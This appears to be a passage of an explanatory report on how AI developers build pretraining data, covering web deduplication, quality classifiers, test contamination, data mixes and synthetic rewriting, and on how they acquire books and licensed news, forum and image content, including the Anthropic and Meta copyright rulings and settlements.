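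Removing more copies doesn't always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 releases at once, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest releases, yet the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with all the duplicates. They then trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 release that had survived and another on the text removed from it, and the second model was better. The surviving text had more advertisements, jumbled lists of keywords and bad formatting, probably because good pages stay online for years and turn up again in later releases, while much of the junk appears only once. Hugging Face settled on removing duplicates within each release separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that stays online can therefore still appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

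### Training a quality classifier

Rules can't distinguish a good explanation from a dull advertisement with correct punctuation, so developers train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and discard the documents with low scores. The examples used to train the classifier determine which documents it scores highly.

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. Hugging Face then trained a much smaller model to predict these grades and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of text, which took 6,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips. It kept the pages with a grade of 3 or more, which made up less than a tenth of the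 text.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on words and pairs of words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5 (a collection of instructions with answers) and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half was a random sample of web pages that had already passed the rule-based filters. The classifier therefore learned to separate clear answers from ordinary web pages, and the team kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

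The choice of examples made a large difference. In tests with models of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training on text chosen by the team's classifier gave a CORE score of 41.0. Using Wikipedia as the good examples instead gave 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and linked web pages, similar to what OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. Keeping the top 20% of text instead of the top 10% lowered the team's score to 38.7.

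Adding a classifier to the earlier steps has improved models' test scores. At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues measured a CORE score of 27.5 with rules and deduplication alone and 30.2 with the classifier as well. Penedo and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. With FineWeb-Edu, the score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. These models were small, and guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the MMLU gain is less impressive than the ARC gain. The largest DataComp-LM model produced a stronger result, scoring 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing.

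Li and colleagues found that human ratings of quality had only limited value for choosing training data. In these pipelines, "good" text is text that raises a model's test scores, and a page can do that without being true or well written. The classifiers that select this text respond to a page's style and don't check its facts, so they are also a possible target for tampering.

### Personal data, unsafe material and test questions

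FineWeb finds email addresses and public IP addresses by their typical patterns and replaces them. Names, telephone numbers and home addresses don't fit those patterns, so they stay in the text unless another filter removes the page. This helps explain the UK regulator's complaint that developers don't know enough about the personal data in their datasets.

The simplest protection against pornography and spam is a list of banned websites. In *CuraWeb*, such a list removed about 5.5% of the documents left after deduplication. Hugging Face also uses a list, but acknowledges that a significant number of toxic documents remain. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained mostly on English and Chinese web text, adds a classifier that checks each page for prohibited content. These checks are for offensive or forbidden material, so screening for text planted to change a model is a separate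 task. Researchers haven't settled whether removing offensive text even helps. Mohri and colleagues cite 2025 research arguing that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct in post-training.

The answers to test questions are often online, and if a model has trained on them, its test score partly measures memory. Li and colleagues searched their data for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag together with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained the model again. The scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions had probably not inflated the original scores.

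The AI company Reflection describes a stricter rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection splits each test question into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and removes any training document that contains at least 30% of them. A question of 42 tokens has 30 such sequences, so nine matches are enough to remove the document. This method could miss a reworded question, so for its programming exercises Reflection also compares meaning and uses a language model to check whether a training solution would solve the test problem with only trivial changes.

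### What newer pipelines changed

Beam has the most detailed published account of a recent large pipeline. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The table compares the later steps with FineWeb's, in trillions of tokens. Beam's figures exclude languages other than English, which Reflection processed separately.

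| | FineWeb (2024) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing near-copies | 36 | 111.0 |
| After removing near-copies | 20 | 52.7 |
| After rule-based filters | 15 | 19.5 |
| After the quality classifier | 1.3 | 9.7 |

The columns start at different stages of filtering, because FineWeb's 36 trillion tokens had already passed a language filter and a first set of rules. Even so, Reflection's classifier kept half of the text it scored, while Hugging Face's kept about 9%.

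Reflection also sorts pages by subject before it applies any rules, and mathematics, code and science each have their own filters. To test the effect of skipping this step, the company ran a widely used older set of rules on the technical text it had accepted. Those rules would have deleted between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. FineWeb's shortage of code was therefore part of a wider problem with rules designed for prose.

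Developers have since built more ambitious classifiers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* uses language models to score each page on several qualities, including factual accuracy, coherence and density of information. Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand pages and trained its own small classifier on the labels. It then compared this classifier with the two from 2024 on a hand-picked set of good and bad pages. Reflection's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for DataComp-LM's and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's. Random guessing would score 50%.

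That comparison favours Reflection, which chose the pages partly to expose typical mistakes and defined what counted as good. A better test is to train models on the text each classifier selects. With DataComp-LM's classifier, Reflection would have needed 1.35 times as much computing to predict general web text equally well. This advantage is smaller than the first comparison suggests, and it is still the company's own measurement.

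Some developers still use the 2024 filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, most of them from FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM dataset. Its developers relied on the original filtering and didn't remove pages that appear in both datasets. Any mistakes the two classifiers made in 2024 therefore carried over into the 2026 model's training data.

### The data mix

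After filtering, a developer decides how much of the training each source will supply. This data mix can differ greatly from the sources' shares of the available text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and trains on 10 trillion. A source with 100 billion tokens makes up 1% of the text. If the developer gives it 5% of the training, then training draws 500 billion tokens from it and goes through the whole source five times, five times as often as its size implies. The remaining text gets slightly less than one pass. In general, the number of passes is

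passes = (share of training × total training tokens) ÷ tokens in the source

An excellent textbook collection gains influence in this way, and so does every error in it.

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 13.7 trillion unique tokens, so each was used 1.73 times on average. Code made up 27% of the pool but 35% of the training tokens, and was used 2.32 times on average. Web pages in languages other than English made up 12% of the pool but only 5% of the training tokens. They were used 0.71 times on average, less than a third as often as code, so some were never used.

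Developers can also use some pages from a single source more often than others. Reflection divided its English web pages into 20 tiers by quality score, following a method from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reflection discarded the lowest 11 tiers, repeated the best pages about twice and used the other remaining pages less often. This was about 10% more efficient than treating all the pages in the top nine tiers equally.

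The benefit of repeating training data begins to shrink after about four passes, according to research that Mohri and colleagues summarise. This makes small-scale tests misleading, because a short training run may never repeat any data. Reflection addresses this by shrinking the available data along with the test model, so that each source still gets the same number of passes.

Adding respected sources does not always improve the training data. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The CORE score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 when it came from their own strictly filtered dataset.

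### What the filters lose

**Dialects and minority subjects.** Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb before and after educational filtering. The shares of education, history and politics grew, while those of business, law, entertainment, travel and property shrank. A model trained on the filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on the unfiltered version. The unfiltered model better predicted text from 4chan and Gab, forums known for abusive posts, but also a collection of tweets that represents African-American English. A filter that selects for textbook style removes informal speech, whether or not anyone would object to it. This is one measurement on one dialect, and it doesn't show how much worse a finished chatbot would serve people who write that way.

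Developers who choose filters by test scores may end up with data that suits the tests better than it suits users. FineWeb-Edu is made up of web pages that resemble school lessons, and models trained on it improve most on school and exam questions. Earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve a model's test scores without making it better at predicting high-quality text.

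The *Olmo 3* team tried to guard against this by holding out several tests that it didn't run before release. On the mathematics tests used during development, the larger Olmo 3 model scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (61.9 to 62.0). It trailed on the held-out mathematics test (29.6 to 40.3), which is what tuning to the development tests would produce. In programming, however, its lead was larger on the held-out test (21.8 to 11.8) than on the development tests (39.7 to 36.3). Tests also differ in style and difficulty, so neither comparison can establish whether such tuning occurred.

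A strict filter can leave too little text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about four times as many as in the whole DataComp-LM selection. Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes on each for many passes. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

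Larger models could be trained on a surprising amount of junk text with little harm. When the team added documents with their words shuffled into random order, models with 330 million parameters improved, given enough training. One possible reason is that a shuffled sentence about Paris still contains "France" and "capital", so a large model can learn that the words belong together. The team does expect harm from false text that looks like good text, such as a confident statement that the capital of France is Copenhagen. To see how common such text is, the team had a language model check Common Crawl pages against exam questions. Pages supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it. In astronomy, for example, there were on average 2.03 supporting pages per question and 0.14 contradicting ones.

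This seriously challenges the idea that low-quality text is harmful in itself, but it doesn't yet give developers a reason to switch off their filters. The team estimates that the unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool would overtake the RefinedWeb selection at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run it could find an estimate for and ten times one forecast for 2030. The estimate also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, which contains many more duplicates. Until that much computing is available, the practical lesson is to filter less strictly as models grow. In Reflection's own tests, too, the best number of quality tiers to keep rose from three for its smallest models to six for the largest it tested, and it chose nine for Beam.

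### Text written by AI models

A developer can have a language model rewrite a mediocre page instead of discarding it. Reflection does this on a large scale in a stage between pretraining and post-training. The first part of that stage uses 850 billion tokens. Models turn passages from technical web pages, research papers and licensed textbooks into tutorials and discussions. They also turn calculations from papers into exercises that supply the context and withhold the result. The rewritten versions spell out the intermediate steps that research papers tend to skip.

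Rewriting can introduce errors. Reflection checks exercises against the source's answer where there is one, and runs code or checks the mathematics where it can. For tutorials, which have no single correct answer, another language model judges whether the text is accurate and faithful to the source. Reflection also spreads the work over many different models so that no single model's quirks dominate the data, though this can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

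Developers control that kind of synthetic data and can label it, but they have much less control over AI-written pages that other people publish and crawlers collect. Mohri and colleagues expect such pages to make up a growing share of Common Crawl and say the effect on training is unclear. They couldn't measure that effect in their experiments because their data ends before 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, by contrast, draws on Common Crawl up to October 2025.

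The existing filters are unlikely to keep these pages out. A classifier that rewards clear, helpful explanations will probably give high scores to a chatbot's answer, even a wrong one. Fluent errors are the kind of text that Mohri and colleagues expect to be harmful. Deduplication won't remove the pages if each one words the same mistake differently. A developer could avoid most AI-written text by using only crawls from before 2023, but would then have no web text about anything that has happened since.

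## How do developers obtain books?

Developers want large numbers of books because, unlike most web pages, books are long and usually edited, and they often cover a subject in more depth than any free website. Developers have obtained them from collections of out-of-copyright books, from pirate libraries, by buying and scanning printed copies, and under licences from publishers. Most of the evidence comes from two lawsuits brought by authors, one against Anthropic and one against Meta.

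### Why developers want books

A novel or a textbook keeps referring to things it introduced many pages earlier, and a model has to keep track of them to predict the next token well. Training on books therefore helps a model work with more text at once, as U.S. District Judge Vince Chhabria explains in his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent". Books also tend to have better grammar than text from the internet.

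Anthropic had similar reasons. According to the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a top model. It particularly valued "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have managed without books by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and computing.

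Meta downloaded a pirate library in October 2022 to find out whether it was worth training on, and Anthropic compared the effects of using more books, fewer books and different books. The rulings don't include the results of either experiment. The closest public measurement is from DataComp-LM, which tested mixing respected sources, including books, into web text. That test can't separate the effect of the books from that of the other sources, and it is probably a poor measure of how well a model handles long texts.

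### Free collections, legal and pirated

The legally simplest source is the public domain, works that copyright no longer protects. In the United States this includes books published before 1931 and some later ones. Meta trained its first two Llama models partly on Project Gutenberg, a free collection mostly of such books. These books are well edited, but they contain nothing about modern medicine or computing. Chhabria expected a model trained only on public-domain books to lag significantly behind one also trained on copyrighted books, but he inferred this from the general benefit of more text and had no direct comparison.

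Pirate libraries (also called shadow libraries) offer copyrighted books for free download without permission. Anthropic has used them to obtain books. Early in 2021, soon after the company was founded that January, its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup's order states that Anthropic knew all three were pirated. Chief executive Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books.

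Meta tried to license books before it turned to piracy. In spring 2023, when negotiations were going badly, staff raised the matter with Mark Zuckerberg, and the company decided to train on the LibGen books it already had. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it, and stopped pursuing licences. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries.

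Strangers have scanned or converted pirated books and passed the files on, so a developer would need another copy of a book to check that its text matches the publisher's. Neither case was about altered text.

### How Anthropic bought and scanned books

For legal reasons, Anthropic eventually became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

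Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, many of them used. Contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw away the paper. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text, and Anthropic built its own catalogue for the files. A book scanned this way has much better provenance than a downloaded one, because the developer starts from a printed edition and knows which contractor handled it.

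The scanned and pirated books went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers searched it by language, subject and author, and copied the books they thought best for a particular model. Software removed headers, footers and page numbers, and could drop duplicates, before turning the text into tokens. Alsup found that the library lacked internal controls on access and use, and that hundreds of engineers could make copies from it. He was concerned with unauthorised copying, but weak access controls are also relevant to tampering.

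The share of the training data that came from books isn't public. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what was in its data mixes, then took it back in April 2025, and the dispute over it was still open when Alsup ruled.

### What Alsup decided

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor favours the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that the copy serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Anthropic asked Alsup to rule, without a trial, that all its copying was fair use. He therefore had to resolve doubtful facts in favour of the authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, so his account of events leans towards their version.

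On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled differently on each kind of copying. He ruled that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" and comparing it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. The authors argued that AI models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that the same complaint could be made about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition.

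This part of the ruling depends on what users could see. Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised many of the books almost word for word. But Anthropic had software filtering what the model sent to users, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached them. If it had, he wrote, "this would be a different case".

Alsup ruled that the scanning was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each printed copy, replaced it with one digital copy, destroyed the original and kept the digital copy within the company. Because the number of copies didn't increase, Alsup considered this a clearer case of fair use than earlier ones in which the copier kept the original. The ruling leaves authors with little, since nobody has to pay them when a used copy is sold.

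Anthropic lost on the pirated library. Alsup treated building a permanent collection as a separate use from training, because the company kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Each pirated copy took the place of one it could have bought. As Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out, he didn't decide whether a company may pirate a book only for training, but he wrote that he doubted anyone could justify it, even if they deleted the file immediately afterwards. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

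### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled in August 2025, before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the $1.5 billion fund covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each. Lawyers' fees and expenses of about $104 million reduce that to around $2,900, which authors and publishers split when both hold rights.

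The list of works is much shorter than the more than seven million copies the company had downloaded, partly because many of those copies were duplicates (five were of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example). Registration may also have limited the list, since HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* describes the works on it as registered titles. Owners of books that aren't on the list receive nothing but keep their right to sue.

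Qazinform's *Anthropic to pay $1.5B to authors and creators over AI training* puts the $3,000 per work at about four times the legal minimum for ordinary infringement, which is $750. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, and at that rate 482,000 works would have cost about $72 billion. Some press reports mentioned possible damages of hundreds of billions, which would have required a much longer list of works.

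Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, and 350 opt-outs covered another 1,802. Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* reports that some of those who opted out have filed their own lawsuits. The settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025 and excludes its models' outputs. Anthropic must destroy its original LibGen and PiLiMi files, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence, but deleting a file does not change a model already trained on it. PayAuthors, which follows the case for authors, reported in autumn 2026 in *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* that the first payments were due by 15 November 2026.

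Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed after the approval that the ruling on training still stands. That is correct, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the case has ended.

### Why Meta won for a different reason

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided that Meta's training was fair use too. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued over at least 666 downloaded copies of their books. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative, but he considered harm to the market more important and criticised Alsup for "blowing off" that question. He argued that a child who learns to write from books is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little effort.

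Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm authors. First, a model might reproduce their books, but even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, neither side's expert could get more than 50 tokens of any of these books out of Llama. Second, authors might lose licence fees for training. He rejected this argument as circular, because in every fair use case the owner loses the fee for the disputed use, so counting that loss would mean the owner always wins. Third, AI-written books might flood the market and take sales from the originals. He called this market dilution and expected copyright owners to win many future cases by arguing it. He thought it would hurt romance and spy novels more than classics, and might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed.

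These authors had barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales in the period shortly after Llama 3 came out, and the authors offered no figures in reply, so Meta won.

| Issue | Alsup (*Bartz*) | Chhabria (*Kadrey*) |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost licence fees for training count as harm? | No | No |
| Does competition from AI-written books count? | No | Yes, but these authors had no evidence of it |
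| How should a court judge pirated downloads? | As a separate use, building a library, which was not fair | As a step towards training, which was fair on this evidence |

The missing evidence would be difficult to produce. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether those books would compete with these authors' books, how many sales they would take, and how much worse the threat was because Meta had trained on copyrighted books. The last question calls for comparing a model trained with the copyrighted books to one trained without them. Developers are in the best position to make that comparison, and they have little reason to publish it. The Authors Guild (2025), a professional association of writers, understated this difficulty when it said that Meta had won "only on technical grounds".

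Part of the case continues. Meta downloaded the libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default sends pieces of a file to other users during the download. One of its engineers wrote a script to stop the sharing once a download had finished, but the script apparently did not prevent sharing during the download. The authors suing Meta say it therefore distributed pirated books as well as copying them. The two sides were still arguing over evidence on that claim in July 2026.

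### Later rulings

The Third Circuit appears to be the first US federal appeals court to rule on AI training. On 29 September 2026 it decided that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had no fair use defence for training on 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the court found the use was only minimally transformative and harmed a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

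Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count the loss of that kind of fee, but the decisions don't flatly contradict each other. Chhabria's objection applies to transformative uses, and ROSS was building a research tool to compete with Westlaw. The Third Circuit also noted that the tool couldn't generate new text, which sets it apart from chatbots. Even so, authors can now cite a decision in which an appeals court treated lost training licences as real harm. The decision doesn't bind the courts in California or New York. OpenAI asked a judge in New York on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use.

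### Licences from publishers

Developers license some books. Reflection, for example, used licensed textbooks for Beam, and Alsup mentions an agreement between a large technology company and a major publisher. Meta's failed attempt shows why such deals are hard to make on a large scale. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation existed to license those rights collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights held them only for certain regions. Some publishers apparently never replied, and only one proposed a price.

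Anthropic argued in its case that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the books were worth to it, and that developers would stop dealing with the owners or abandon the technology. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. Chhabria was much more skeptical when Meta made the same argument. He reasoned that if books are as valuable as developers claim, developers will pay for them, and publishers will get the necessary rights from their authors and sell access to many titles at once. Every author in the Meta case said they were open to licensing, and no AI company had ever asked them.

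Price is a bigger obstacle than Chhabria allows. Alsup estimated that a developer needs hundreds of thousands of books per model even when books are only a small part of the mix. Meta's $100 million would have come to $500 per book for 200,000 books. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic later paid, the same sum would have covered about 33,000 works. Meta could probably have afforded far more than $100 million, since it was forecasting at least $460 billion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. But under Alsup's ruling a developer can buy a used copy, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything, so publishers are in a weak position to ask for much more than the price of a used book.

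## What do developers buy from news publishers, forums, image libraries and music companies?

Developers can buy and scan used books without paying the publishers, but they can't buy future news or a forum's database secondhand. To get those, they have to crawl whatever is public or sign a contract with the owner. The European form only requires developers to say whether such contracts exist, so the details come mostly from sellers' announcements, earnings reports, lawsuits and the press.

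### Training rights and display rights

Press reports use "AI deal" for two kinds of purchase. A training right lets a developer copy an archive into its training data. Training on the text changes the model's parameters, and the effect lasts after the contract ends unless the developer trains a new model without the text. A display right lets a product use the owner's material to answer questions. Software searches the publisher's articles and places relevant passages in the model's input, and the product shows a summary or quotation, usually with a link. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so a publisher can remove its articles from the system. ProRata (2025), which builds answer engines for publishers' websites, advertises this "full removability" in its agreement with a Danish publishers' collective.

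Only training rights affect what a model learns, and news coverage seldom makes clear whether a deal includes them. For example, Meta signed contracts with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others in December 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (2026) describes these contracts as bringing the outlets' reporting into Meta's chatbot answers, which is display rather than training. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* describes the same contracts as incorporating the content into Llama, Meta's language model, which sounds like training.

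### News

News Corp sold Meta the rights to use current American and British articles in its AI products and to train on News Corp's archives. According to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, Meta will pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years. The figures come from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

The Decoder puts News Corp's earlier contract with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, the same as Meta's maximum. When the companies announced it in May 2024, they said OpenAI could display current and archived articles in answers and use them to enhance its products. That wording could include training but doesn't confirm it. A price per article can't be calculated for either contract, because each fee covers several rights and the companies haven't said how many articles are involved.

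People Inc., an American magazine publisher, has been more open about what it sells. In Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, the publisher's chief innovation officer says the contracts with OpenAI and Meta include "some amount of training" and give unlimited access to the agreed content. Microsoft instead pays each time its marketplace supplies an article in response to a request.

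Other contracts seem to cover only display. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* reports that The Washington Post's 2025 agreement lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links but doesn't mention training. *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) cites people familiar with the agreement, who said Meta bought Reuters articles in 2024 to answer questions about current events.

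CNN's multiyear agreement with Google, announced on 15 October 2026, is hard to classify. TheWrap reports that the network didn't disclose the price, the products involved or whether Google may train on its journalism. Google's wider news programme suggests that the agreement covers the right to display that journalism. At the programme's launch in December 2025, Google said it was paying for "extended display rights and content delivery methods", and *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) notes that the company avoided the word "licensing". More than 400 publications now take part, according to CNA's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program*.

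Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and GQ, has reportedly signed a multiyear contract with Meta. Two unnamed people told Digiday in November 2026 that the departing chief executive had disclosed it at a staff meeting. Neither company has confirmed the contract, and its terms aren't public. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, thinks Meta needs product journalism for its assistant's shopping features. If he's right, this contract would also be mainly for displaying content.

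| Contract | Training | Display in answers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Possible under the announced wording | Yes | Over $250 million for five years |
| News Corp and Meta | Yes, archives | Yes, current articles | Up to $50 million a year |
| People Inc. and OpenAI or Meta | Some | Yes | Flat fee, amount undisclosed |
| People Inc. and Microsoft | Not mentioned | Yes | Per use, rate undisclosed |
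| Washington Post and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Reuters and Meta | Not mentioned | Yes | Undisclosed |
| CNN and Google | Undisclosed | Yes, in experimental features | Undisclosed |
| Condé Nast and Meta (unconfirmed) | Unknown | Probable | Unknown |

Display rights have become the more valuable part of a deal for publishers, because a developer needs an archive only once but fresh news every day. But these rights don't replace the training data that developers lose when publishers block their crawlers.

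### Reddit

Reddit licenses its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI for training. Google's contract dates from 2024 and reportedly pays $60 million a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*. Reddit's filing for its stock market listing that year counted more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments, which allows a rough price:

$60 million ÷ 17 billion items ≈ $0.0035, or about a third of a cent per item per year

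If an item averages 50 tokens, which is only a guess, Google pays about $70 a year per million tokens of forum text. Anthropic's settlement with authors works out at $30,000 per million tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens per book. That rate comes from settling a piracy lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to what a willing buyer would pay for books, but forum text is cheap in bulk if the settlement rate is more than 400 times higher.

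Reddit's contract with Google is close to expiring, and in July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's executives were debating whether to renew it. They complain that Google's AI summaries use Reddit's material to answer questions, which removes the reason to visit Reddit. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes chief executive Steve Huffman as saying that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit".

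Reddit might give up its licensing income to protect its advertising revenue, which is much larger. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter advertising revenue of $847 million and "other revenue" of $48 million. The second figure includes the AI licences, according to Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google's Access to Its Content* (2026). If AI answers cost Reddit 6% of its advertising revenue, it would lose about $51 million a quarter, more than it earns from all its licences. Reddit warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Advertising revenue would probably fall by less, because most of it comes from people who log in or use the app. As of 2 November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic* still described the licence renewal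 as uncertain.

Reddit is also trying to make unlicensed use more expensive. Its users keep the copyright in their posts, so its lawsuit against Anthropic relies mainly on the user agreement, which restricts scraping. Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims and that federal law barred them. In September 2026 a judge largely disagreed and let the claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition proceed, according to The National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). The judge dismissed two other claims but allowed Reddit to rewrite them, and hasn't decided whether Anthropic did anything wrong. If Reddit's theory holds, a developer could be liable for scraping a forum even if it won a fair use argument.

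### VerticalScope and payment per accepted token

VerticalScope is a Canadian company that owns more than 1,200 enthusiast forums about cars and other hobbies. On 11 November 2026, it announced agreements with two frontier AI laboratories that it is not allowed to name. The agreements cover only some of its forums, and the company expects the first revenue from them in the fourth quarter.

The agreements provide for two possible fees. One depends on "the volume of tokens accepted", with possible later deliveries of new posts. The other depends on how much the content contributes to AI-generated answers. The fees correspond closely to a right to train on the content and a right to display it, although the announcement mentions only use in the laboratories' "models and products". In 2025 VerticalScope had already offered its archive for both purposes.

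The announcement doesn't define acceptance. It might only mean that files arrive complete and in the right format. A stricter and more likely meaning is that a laboratory pays for text that passes its own checks, such as deduplication and quality scoring. In that case,

payment = price per token × tokens delivered × share accepted

Suppose VerticalScope delivers 100 billion tokens. A laboratory with a filter as strict as the FineWeb-Edu classifier would accept about 9 billion, while one that kept half of the text, as Reflection's classifier did for Beam, would accept 50 billion. At the same price per accepted token, the seller would earn more than five times as much from the second laboratory for the same posts. The price per token therefore means little unless the contract also sets the standard for accepting text.

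When a laboratory pays per accepted token, VerticalScope earns nothing for spam and duplicates, so it has a reason to remove them before delivery. Under a flat fee, the laboratory would be paying for that junk. It would help if the laboratories explained their rejections, but that would reveal something about filters they keep secret. An accepted post may still be inaccurate, since quality classifiers mostly respond to style.

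The buyer has most of the bargaining power. It decides what passes, and the seller can't check the count without a right to audit it. The usage fee favors the buyer even more, because the announcement says the counterparty determines it. RavenPack's *Bigdata.com Launches the Tokenization of Content* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement for retrieval, in which each provider sets its own published price per token and is paid whenever an AI agent retrieves an excerpt. Sellers could still lose revenue, because RavenPack says its system can send about 200 relevant tokens instead of a 20,000-token document. A provider would then have to charge 100 times as much per token to earn the same amount from an answer.

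VerticalScope also negotiated while its monthly users were falling, from 83 million to 76.8 million, as search traffic declined, according to PYMNTS's *VerticalScope Turns 2 Billion Forum Posts Into AI Shopping Revenue*. Many of its posts have been public for years, so the laboratories may already have copies from their crawlers or Common Crawl. If so, they are paying for a complete set, new posts and permission to use them.

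### Images

Stock libraries already had millions of pictures with written descriptions and a contract with each photographer, which is what developers of image models need. Shutterstock agreed in 2023 to supply OpenAI with images, video, music and their descriptions for six years. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple had also signed training contracts with Shutterstock, initially worth $25 million to $50 million each, for access to hundreds of millions of files. If a contract covered 300 million files, each file would cost 8 to 17 cents.

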